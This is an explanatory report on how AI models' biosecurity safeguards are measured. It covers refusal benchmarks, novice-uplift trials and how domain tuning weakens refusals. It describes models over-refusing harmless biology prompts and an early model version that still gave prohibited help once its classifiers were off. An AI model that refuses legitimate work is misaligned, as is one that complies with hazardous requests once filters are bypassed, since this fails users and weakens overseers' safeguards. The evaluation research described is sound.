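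In April, SecureBio had measured 52% for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's leading model gained about nine points on this test in roughly seven months. The latest gain, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, was smaller, at about three points, and with 322 questions the standard error of a single score is nearly three points. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on a test of molecular biology and on one of highly specialised knowledge, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

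A test with set answers also can't show whether a model has dangerous ideas of its own. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw such ideas out of a railfree version. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that they found the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Two people using open-ended prompts could have missed something, but their finding fits the mixed results on the knowledge tests.

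### What "refusal-corrected" means

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the count, so the 61% is a refusal-corrected score. A public user might get much less help, because the model or its classifiers may refuse some questions.

The correction makes it possible to compare versions of a model with different safeguards. SecureBio plotted four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, and all scored between about 59% and 62%. One would expect this if the versions contain the same virology knowledge and differ mainly in how much of it they reveal.

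The correction can mislead when a model refuses a lot. Suppose one model answers all 300 questions in a test and gets 195 right, or 65%. Another refuses 270, answers the remaining 30 and gets 21 right, or 70%. The second model looks better, but it may have refused the hardest questions. SecureBio's April tests produced a similar result. On a set of questions about human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost none. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher on the rest. SecureBio fades such results on its charts as a warning, but readers who see only the score miss that warning.

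Even deciding which answers to exclude takes judgement. In some of SecureBio's longer tasks, GPT-5.5 said it could not help and then offered an alternative that contained part of the solution. In one task, it began every run with a refusal but still earned some marks. If a tester removes all such runs, the corrected score leaves out help that the user received.

### A weakness behind the classifiers

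SecureBio also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a prohibited task, which the model should always refuse. With the classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% of the requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This reduces the immediate risk, but a user could apply the same help to the original material.

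Classifiers blocked every request to the versions with full safeguards throughout the assessment, so a tester with access only to the public product would have reported a perfect score and missed the problem. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the release. The updated model refused every request with its classifiers off.

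SecureBio doesn't say what caused the weakness or how OpenAI fixed it. A complete change on one benchmark is good evidence that the model now refuses that task, but weaker evidence that it refuses other prohibited tasks, because a developer can fix the behaviour a tester found without fixing its cause.

The finding matters most for trusted access. SecureBio notes that a developer may disable classifiers for vetted users, and that other users may bypass them. OpenAI already does not use real-time blocking on GPT-Rosalind-5.5. If OpenAI had given vetted users the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without real-time blocking, it would not have refused about 98 in 100 requests for the prohibited help.

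Tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer who tunes a general model for biology needs to repeat tests like SecureBio's on the tuned version, with the classifiers off, even if the general model passed.

A model's refusals can also vary with the user, so it is not always obvious which setting to test. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with people it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with an ordinary account would see only the standard behaviour.

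SecureBio depends on developers for early access and sometimes asks them to cover the costs of an assessment. According to its published principles, it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it chooses its own methods. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reassurance about SecureBio's independence, since it criticises a model that OpenAI was about to release.

### Two scores instead of one

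A single refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Suppose a test has 20 hazardous requests and 80 harmless ones. Model A refuses 18 of the hazardous requests and two of the harmless ones, while Model B refuses two of the hazardous requests and 18 of the harmless ones. Both have a refusal rate of 20%, but Model B answers nine times as many hazardous requests as Model A (18 versus two) and refuses nine times as many harmless ones.

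*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is SecureBio's refusal benchmark. It follows the three groups of topics that SecureBio uses to decide who should get an answer, with 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research and 144 on harmless biology. Each model gets two scores, which are the share of prompts in the first two groups that it refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. Fifteen experts wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

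The harmless prompts are harder to judge than most everyday biology questions. Ten of their 24 themes are borderline, covering general or widely known information about risky subjects. A model that wrongly refuses 20% of the harmless prompts would probably refuse a far smaller share of the questions in a school biology course.

Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. If the developer's filter blocked a request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained the specific information the user had asked for. A response that did counted as an answer even if it included a warning or began by refusing, and a response that offered only generalities counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed about 96% of the time. They did not assess accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer about a dangerous topic got the same mark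 as working instructions.

The 52 models tested, from ten developers, refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of hazardous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model. Most models answered more than 98%. The wrongly refused prompts were mostly close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous.

An average score can hide weak safeguards in a particular subject. Marshall and colleagues found one theme, which they do not name publicly, on which most models answered every hazardous prompt. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes that the four most cautious models made on hazardous prompts.

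The combined score for hazardous prompts is also unsuitable for a trusted-access model. SecureBio thinks such a model should answer the 149 dual-use prompts and refuse the 249 most dangerous ones. A model that did exactly this would score 249 out of 398, or 62.6%, slightly below the 67.2% that GPT-5.5 scored in May as a public model. A developer testing a model like GPT-Rosalind would need to report the three groups separately to show whether the model refuses the right prompts.

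### Safeguards that change after release

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July and found large changes. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly and in November reported changes in two newer models.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
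| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Stayed near 97–99% |

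Gemini's refusals all came from the model itself in May, but by July almost all came from a separate filter. SecureBio infers that Google added or tightened a classifier. It also traces the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to system-level blocks. Developers can change such blocks without retraining or renaming a model, so a customer may notice only that a question that worked last week is now blocked.

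By autumn, false refusals were a bigger problem than the first BioTIER results had suggested. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 refused nearly two-thirds of the prompts that SecureBio's experts considered harmless. A week later it refused 43%, still a far higher share than any model in the original comparison had refused. Anthropic had given Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, whose classifier it had already rewritten once to reduce false refusals.

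Because of these changes, refusal rates that OpenAI or Anthropic report accurately in a system card at launch may be wrong a month later. A developer could repeat a fixed set of tests after each change to a classifier and publish the date with each score.

The Gemini result also suggests that a model can be made safer without becoming much less useful. Google's filter raised refusals of hazardous prompts by 28 points with almost no effect on harmless ones. Developers with weak safeguards can probably make similar gains. Those whose models already refuse 95% of hazardous prompts have less room to improve, because most of the remaining decisions concern cases on which experts might also disagree.

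### The same task with a different target

BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and less practical than its hazardous ones, so a model could do well partly by refusing anything long and technical. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by writing 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asks for the same kind of work on three proteins: one from the human body, one from a more dangerous microbe and one linked to the most tightly controlled organisms or to toxins. The three groups of prompts, divided by type of protein, don't differ significantly in length, and no technical keyword appears in only one group.

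In May, 19 models were tested on all 141 prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but a model's overall rate was a poor guide to how well it distinguished dual-use prompts from benign ones. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, had the highest rate, refusing 95.3% of the dual-use prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts but only 3.0% of the benign ones.

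Weidener and colleagues measure the difference with Youden's J, which is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds of prompt at the same rate scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored 0.787 and Kimi scored 0.038, although Kimi refused about twice as many prompts overall. For the invented models above, J would be 0.875 for Model A (18/20 − 2/80) and −0.125 for Model B (2/20 − 18/80).

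J also falls when a model becomes stricter without becoming safer. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. The extra refusals had no benefit on these prompts, though Opus 4.7 may be better at resisting people who try to trick it, which this benchmark doesn't test.

J's usefulness depends on sound judgement about which prompts a model should refuse. RefusalBench classifies prompts by their target, and its dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. One published example asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment, yet J counts a refusal as a success. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with openly harmful aims. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those and only 17% of the ordinary dual-use prompts. This looks well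 calibrated if a model should refuse only requests with harmful aims, but too permissive if it should refuse all work on dangerous targets.

### Hazards hidden in the data

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) treats such prompts differently. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research, and one asks for proteins that bind to a snake toxin, work that scientists do when they develop antivenoms. A model that refuses requests like this would gain credit on RefusalBench but look too strict on BioSecBench-Refusal. Wintermute and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who can use the model, and they don't insist that a model should accept every routine task.

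The other 46 tasks are fictional. Each request sounds ordinary, but inspecting the attached data should reveal a hazard that makes the model stop. These tasks test something that BioTIER doesn't, because a model can refuse the right topics when asked about them and still fail to recognise one of them in a data file.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, so combinations that refused more hazardous tasks generally did so by refusing more tasks of both kinds.

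The likely reason is that most refusals came from the providers' filters, which react to the wording of a request. The routine tasks mention pathogens and toxins openly, while the hazardous ones do not. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%. When the testers asked models to judge a task instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised slightly more of the hidden hazards. This part of the evidence is thin because the filters blocked so many requests before the models could examine them.

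A biology model might do better on these tasks, because recognising a hazard in data takes biological skill. If so, domain tuning could improve a safeguard as well as weaken one. A developer could test this by running a model like GPT-Rosalind and its base model on the tasks with the filters off.

### Whose safeguard did the work?

Companies often build products on another developer's model and add their own safeguards. Someone who tests the finished product may then credit the company with the original provider's refusals. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) separates the company's refusals from the provider's. "Uplift" in the title means changes in benchmark results, not how much a model helps people.

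A request blocked by the provider never reaches the added safeguard, so the gap between refusals of dual-use and harmless prompts is the provider's gap plus whatever the added safeguard contributes on the requests that get through. Mahato tested six combinations of a model and an added safeguard. To pass, a combination had to intervene more often on dual-use prompts than on matched harmless ones and show that it interfered with no more than 20% of legitimate questions.

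Both combinations that passed used the same Claude Opus model. The provider's own refusals produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points. One of the added safeguards reduced the gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, but a test of the final product would have made both safeguards look effective.

Mahato then ran the two successful combinations on 104 new pairs of prompts. They still intervened more often on the hazardous prompts, but they no longer met the 20% limit for interference with harmless ones, where the upper confidence bounds were 51.8% and 40.9%. An added safeguard can't prevent refusals that come from the provider. In an earlier part of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of legitimate questions before they reached any added safeguard, so no product built on it could have met the limit.

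Mahato also tried to measure what information remained in an answer after a safeguard edited it, but none of the automatic graders met the standards he had set in advance. The study therefore supports conclusions about which layer acted, but Mahato does not claim that any safeguard removed dangerous content or reduced real-world risk.

### When a refusal rate says little about risk

Many answers fall between help and refusal. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial, hedged help on at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such help on 64.3% of the prompts. A yes-or-no score counts each of these answers as either help or refusal, although some contain a useful method and others little more than a warning.

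Models also differ in how useful their answers are when they comply with harmful requests. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* using SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 requests for harmful proteins. They gave the requests to 32 models and used software to check whether each answer contained a plausible protein and whether that protein was likely to be toxic. A model's functional risk is the share of requests for which it complied and its protein was rated both plausible and likely to be toxic.

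Refusal rate did not predict functional risk (correlation −0.05). One model refused 42.3% of the requests and had a risk rate of 24.1%, while another refused none and had a rate of 24.4%. Risk rates among the ten models that refused nothing ranged from 0.0% to 24.4%, because some were too poor at biology to produce a plausible protein.

All five models that refused more than 90% of the requests had risk rates of 1.1% or less. Among the other 27, however, models that refused more tended to have higher risk rates, with a correlation of 0.47. Quan and colleagues think this is because models with partial safeguards were generally also better at writing proteins, so the answers they did give were more likely to pass the checks.

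A developer could therefore tune a model for biology and make it riskier without changing its measured refusal rate. This is a good reason to test the quality of the answers as well as their number. But SPIKE-Bench measures quality only roughly. No laboratory made the proteins, and passing a computer check doesn't show that a protein would fold, work or harm anyone. The toxicity check also removed few candidates, so the results mainly reflect whether a model can write a plausible protein.

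### Are false refusals as serious as misuse?

Designing safeguards involves deciding how many false refusals to accept to stop one dangerous answer. xAI, which makes the Grok models, argues in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that refusing routine work makes it harder for doctors, researchers and monitoring programmes to detect outbreaks early. The company considers this risk "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

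xAI supports its approach with Grok 4.6's results on BioSecBench-Refusal. The model refused 59.2% of the tasks with hidden hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other system in the comparison exceeded 50% on both. It still missed about four hidden hazards in ten and left more than a third of the routine work undone. LatchBio, the company that ran the test and helped to create the benchmark, combines the two rates into one score that gives them equal importance. This matches xAI's view of the risks, and someone who feared missed hazards more could rank the models differently.

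A strong argument for xAI's position is that legitimate requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. A model that wrongly refused just 1% of legitimate requests could turn away far more legitimate users than dangerous ones.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* contrasts help for people trying to cause mass harm with refusals that frustrate students and teachers, affect clinicians and hinder research. One argument is that these two harms differ in scale, because most people who meet a false refusal can rephrase the question, ask a colleague or use another model, while nobody can undo a pandemic.

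As an invented example, suppose a false refusal wastes an hour of someone's time, while a wrong answer on one of the most dangerous topics has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an outbreak that kills a million people. The wrong answer then leads to one death on average, which is plainly worse than a lost hour. But ten million false refusals a year would waste ten million hours, or about 5,000 years of full-time work, and if much of that work was medical research, the delay could lead to deaths too. xAI's claim could therefore be true of the total harm even though it is false when one typical false refusal is compared with one such wrong answer. The company doesn't provide the estimates needed to check this.

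The value of a refusal also depends on what else an attacker can use. Marshall and colleagues found that one open-weight model answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. If its answers are good enough to be useful, another company's strict refusals protect very little. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But refusals by the most capable models still withhold something an attacker can't get elsewhere, and a mistake by one of those models could matter most.

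The right balance between false refusals and harmful answers differs for each group of topics in BioTIER. For the most dangerous topics, few people have a legitimate need and a single answer could do enormous damage, so a developer should accept many false refusals to prevent one. xAI's case is strongest for ordinary biology and for dual-use questions from verified scientists, where refusals are common and an answer is likely to do much less harm. Using the same weights for all three groups would be too permissive for the first and too strict for the others.

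## Trials of whether AI helps novices do biology

Two studies published in February 2026 tested what novices can do in biology with AI's help, and their main results differ. In one study, novices working in a laboratory with AI were no more likely to complete a series of tasks than those with only the internet. In the other, novices working at a computer with AI answered correctly more than three times as often as those without it.

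### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, though about half were studying a biological subject.

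Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group.

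Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were harmless to the public. Active Site gave them a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

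The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.76).

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
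| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but it is one of several comparisons, and leaving out the people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

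Hong and colleagues then measured partial progress by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounts for this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

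### What the result rules out

The non-significant result does not show that AI had no effect. If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, that group would have been ahead. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 raised the success rate by 15 or 20 points, but because the rate without AI was low, they could still have doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

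The main comparison is imprecise because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates it observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, in which AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis gives about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. They chose the method after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but the result fits the pattern of small gains in the table.

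Most experts had expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

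After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

### Biology questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. The ten from outside science and technology alternated between working with AI and without it for two months. The 47 with a technical background each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single long task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a virology design task. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

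AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63–6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI.

Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. In virology troubleshooting, for example, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts using the internet. On molecular biology methods, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The study therefore doesn't show that a novice with AI matches an expert who has the same time, let alone an expert who also has AI.

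The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score with AI. Part of that gap is because the novices used a mixture of models, while the comparison is with the best one. But the novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad. Most tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

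AI gave no advantage on the long virology task, where people scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so AI had less to add.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards failed, since people may not write down every obstacle. The researchers searched for such remarks with automated methods, which also recorded AI refusals for 22% of participants in the condition without AI. This suggests that the coding was unreliable. Another limitation is that the same ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets. The large number of questions only partly makes up for this, because ten people can't represent novices in general.

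### Why the results differ

Both studies relied on the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference. Their age does limit what we can infer from either study about the models of December 2026.

A more likely explanation is that the tasks differ. An expert writing a benchmark question includes the relevant facts, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them. A model can score above most virologists on a written test and still be little use to someone who leaves out the detail that would explain the failure. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem, that benchmarks built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. In November it introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks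 based on raw experimental data. This should narrow the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work, but it still tests how well a model interprets an experiment that somebody else has carried out.

Hands-on skill also matters. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells without contaminating them probably teaches more than reading a description.

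The laboratory group also had much more time, up to 156 hours, so people without AI had weeks to find a good video, fail and try again. AI may therefore have helped some people succeed sooner without greatly increasing the number who succeeded, as the results for growing cells suggest.

People also differed in how well they used AI. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, explains in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. It could underestimate how much the same model would help people with more practice or better software.

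### Bad advice as well as inexperience

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, challenges the view that the models knew enough and the novices lacked the manual skill. It draws on a reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The reanalysis covered DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method at a computer before doing any laboratory work.

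The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. With 29 as the denominator, the success rate is 41%.

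The models often gave incorrect advice and responded badly to poorly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger benefit. Better advice would not necessarily have given everyone a 41% success rate, though, because the people who made the right choices despite the models' errors may also have been better in the laboratory.

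Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But fewer than one in ten completed all three core tasks, even with the equipment and materials supplied.

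### From novices to trained scientists

Neither study provides much evidence about GPT-Rosalind's usual customers, who are mostly trained scientists. AI could help a scientist more than a novice. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. A molecular biologist might have spotted in minutes the bad advice that made some novices fail the whole task. Experts also have the manual skill to carry out a good suggestion.

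On routine work, though, experts have less to gain, since someone who grows cells every week hardly needs help with it. Which group gains more can also depend on the measure. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 80% to 90%. Novices gain more in relative terms, since their rate doubles while the experts' rises by an eighth, but experts gain more in absolute terms, with ten extra successes per hundred people compared with five for novices.

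Trials with novices are relevant to OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1, but a reassuring result from them is no evidence that a model is below the thresholds for new weapons.

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory, or to have tested a biology-tuned model with novices or experts. Anthropic's 16-hour exercises came closer to expert work, but participants wrote reports and there was no comparison group without AI. METR expects expert trials to be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and dual-use work needs stricter oversight.

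Hong and colleagues cite Biomni Lab, a newer biology-specific system, as a reason not to treat their results as a worst case. They say it makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences because of its specialised training. The models they tested misled novices in this kind of work. But general models have also improved at it, so comparing a tuned model with the general models of 2025 would exaggerate the value of tuning.

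### What a trial of a tuned model would compare

To separate the effects of AI, refusals and domain tuning, a trial would need to assign scientists at random to four groups:

- the internet and their usual software, without AI;
- the general model from which the developer made the tuned one;
- the same general model with its biology refusals relaxed;
- the tuned model.

The difference between the first two groups would measure the benefit of general AI. Comparing the second and third would show how much refusals hold scientists back, if the tasks include legitimate requests that the general model declines. The difference between the third and fourth would come mainly from what the model learned in tuning. All four groups would need the same databases and design tools, and the models would need the same computing budget.

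Such a trial would have to be large. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 7.4 points apart on Labwork Bench. If scientists' success rates matched those scores and each scientist attempted one task, a trial would need nearly 700 people in each of the two groups using these models for an 80% chance of a significant result. It would need fewer people if each scientist did several tasks with different models, in random order. The tasks would then have to be similar in difficulty but different enough that doing one didn't teach the answer to another.

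According to METR, the trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR adds that giving participants another model adds little to the cost once a trial has recruited them. Measuring each model's effect separately, however, requires more participants or more tasks.

Four new frontier models came out while the novice trial was running, and OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind in under seven months. At that pace, results from a large trial would probably arrive after a newer version had come out. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmarks that developers use at each release. For GPT-Rosalind, such a trial could show whether a seven-point gain on a protocol benchmark leads to more experiments succeeding.

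## TxGemma and medical chat models: what domain tuning changes elsewhere

OpenAI published no results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 outside biology and chemistry, so most of the evidence on how domain tuning affects a model outside its domain comes from open-weight models. Researchers can download a tuned model and the general model it came from, then give both the same tests.

### TxGemma's two versions

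*TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that Google tuned from its general model Gemma 2 for drug development. Google trained the models on about seven million questions from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of 66 prediction tasks. A typical question gives a molecule's structure as a line of text and asks whether the molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, with A or B as the answer. Other questions have numerical answers.

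Google trained TxGemma-Predict only on these drug-development questions, and TxGemma-Chat on a mix of 30% drug-development questions and 70% general instructions with good responses. The results below are for the largest size, with 27 billion parameters.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Drug-development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 75.38% | Lowest of the three |
| TxGemma-Chat | 73.87% | 30% better than Gemma 2 (median) |
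| TxGemma-Predict | 53.60% | Highest; Chat is 11% worse (median) |

MMLU is a test of 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Gemma 2 scored about 50 points above guessing and Predict less than 29 points above it, so Predict lost more than two-fifths of Gemma 2's advantage. Some of the loss may come from a learned tendency to avoid C and D rather than from missing knowledge, because more than half of Predict's training questions had only A and B as possible answers.

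Predict also became worse at conversation. It can handle prompts in the format it was trained on, but its answers deteriorate when a user departs from that format. Chat can hold a discussion and give reasons for a prediction, such as that a molecule is small and dissolves easily in fat, but those reasons may not be how it reached the answer.

The general material in Chat's training preserved most of Gemma 2's knowledge but made Chat worse at drug development tasks, especially those with numerical answers. However, Google trained Chat and Predict on the same number of tokens, so Chat had less than a third as much training on drug questions. Longer training might have narrowed the 11% gap. Predict is still the better choice for a company that only wants to screen large numbers of molecules quickly, but a chemist who wants to discuss the results needs Chat.

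### Catastrophic forgetting

Wang and colleagues think catastrophic forgetting probably caused TxGemma-Predict to lose the ability to explain its predictions. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks after a model trains on new data.

It happens because a model uses many of the same parameters for different subjects. Tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on the new data. Suppose one adjustment improves the model's predictions of toxicity but makes it confuse two French kings. If the new data contain no history, the training procedure doesn't detect the mistake, so it doesn't correct it. Thousands of such adjustments can badly damage the model's knowledge of other subjects.

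Mixing in general data, which researchers call replay, reduces the damage because a history question in a later batch will expose the mistake, and the next adjustment will partly repair it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting and cites research in which it also improved performance on the new task. *GeRe* (2025) reports that a small, fixed set of general texts was enough to preserve general ability.

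A developer who tunes someone else's model may not have its original training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources of replay material. Jupiter-N's developers reused some of the base model's published post-training data and had the unmodified base model write new examples of the skills they wanted to keep. The second method works even if the original data are secret.

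It is unclear whether larger models need less of this protection. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found less forgetting in larger models, but *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2023 study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A model can lose some of its refusals while keeping its general knowledge. MMLU wouldn't detect this because it contains no requests that a model should refuse.

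In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that tuning on ordinary data can make chat models less safe. In one part of the study, they tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested them with 330 harmful requests. The share of answers given the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

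The general explanation is similar to the one for lost knowledge. Almost every example in an ordinary dataset shows a request followed by an answer, so tuning makes the model more likely to begin answering whatever it is asked. If no example shows a request that the model should decline, nothing in the training counteracts this. The first few words matter a great deal because a model that has begun to answer will usually continue.

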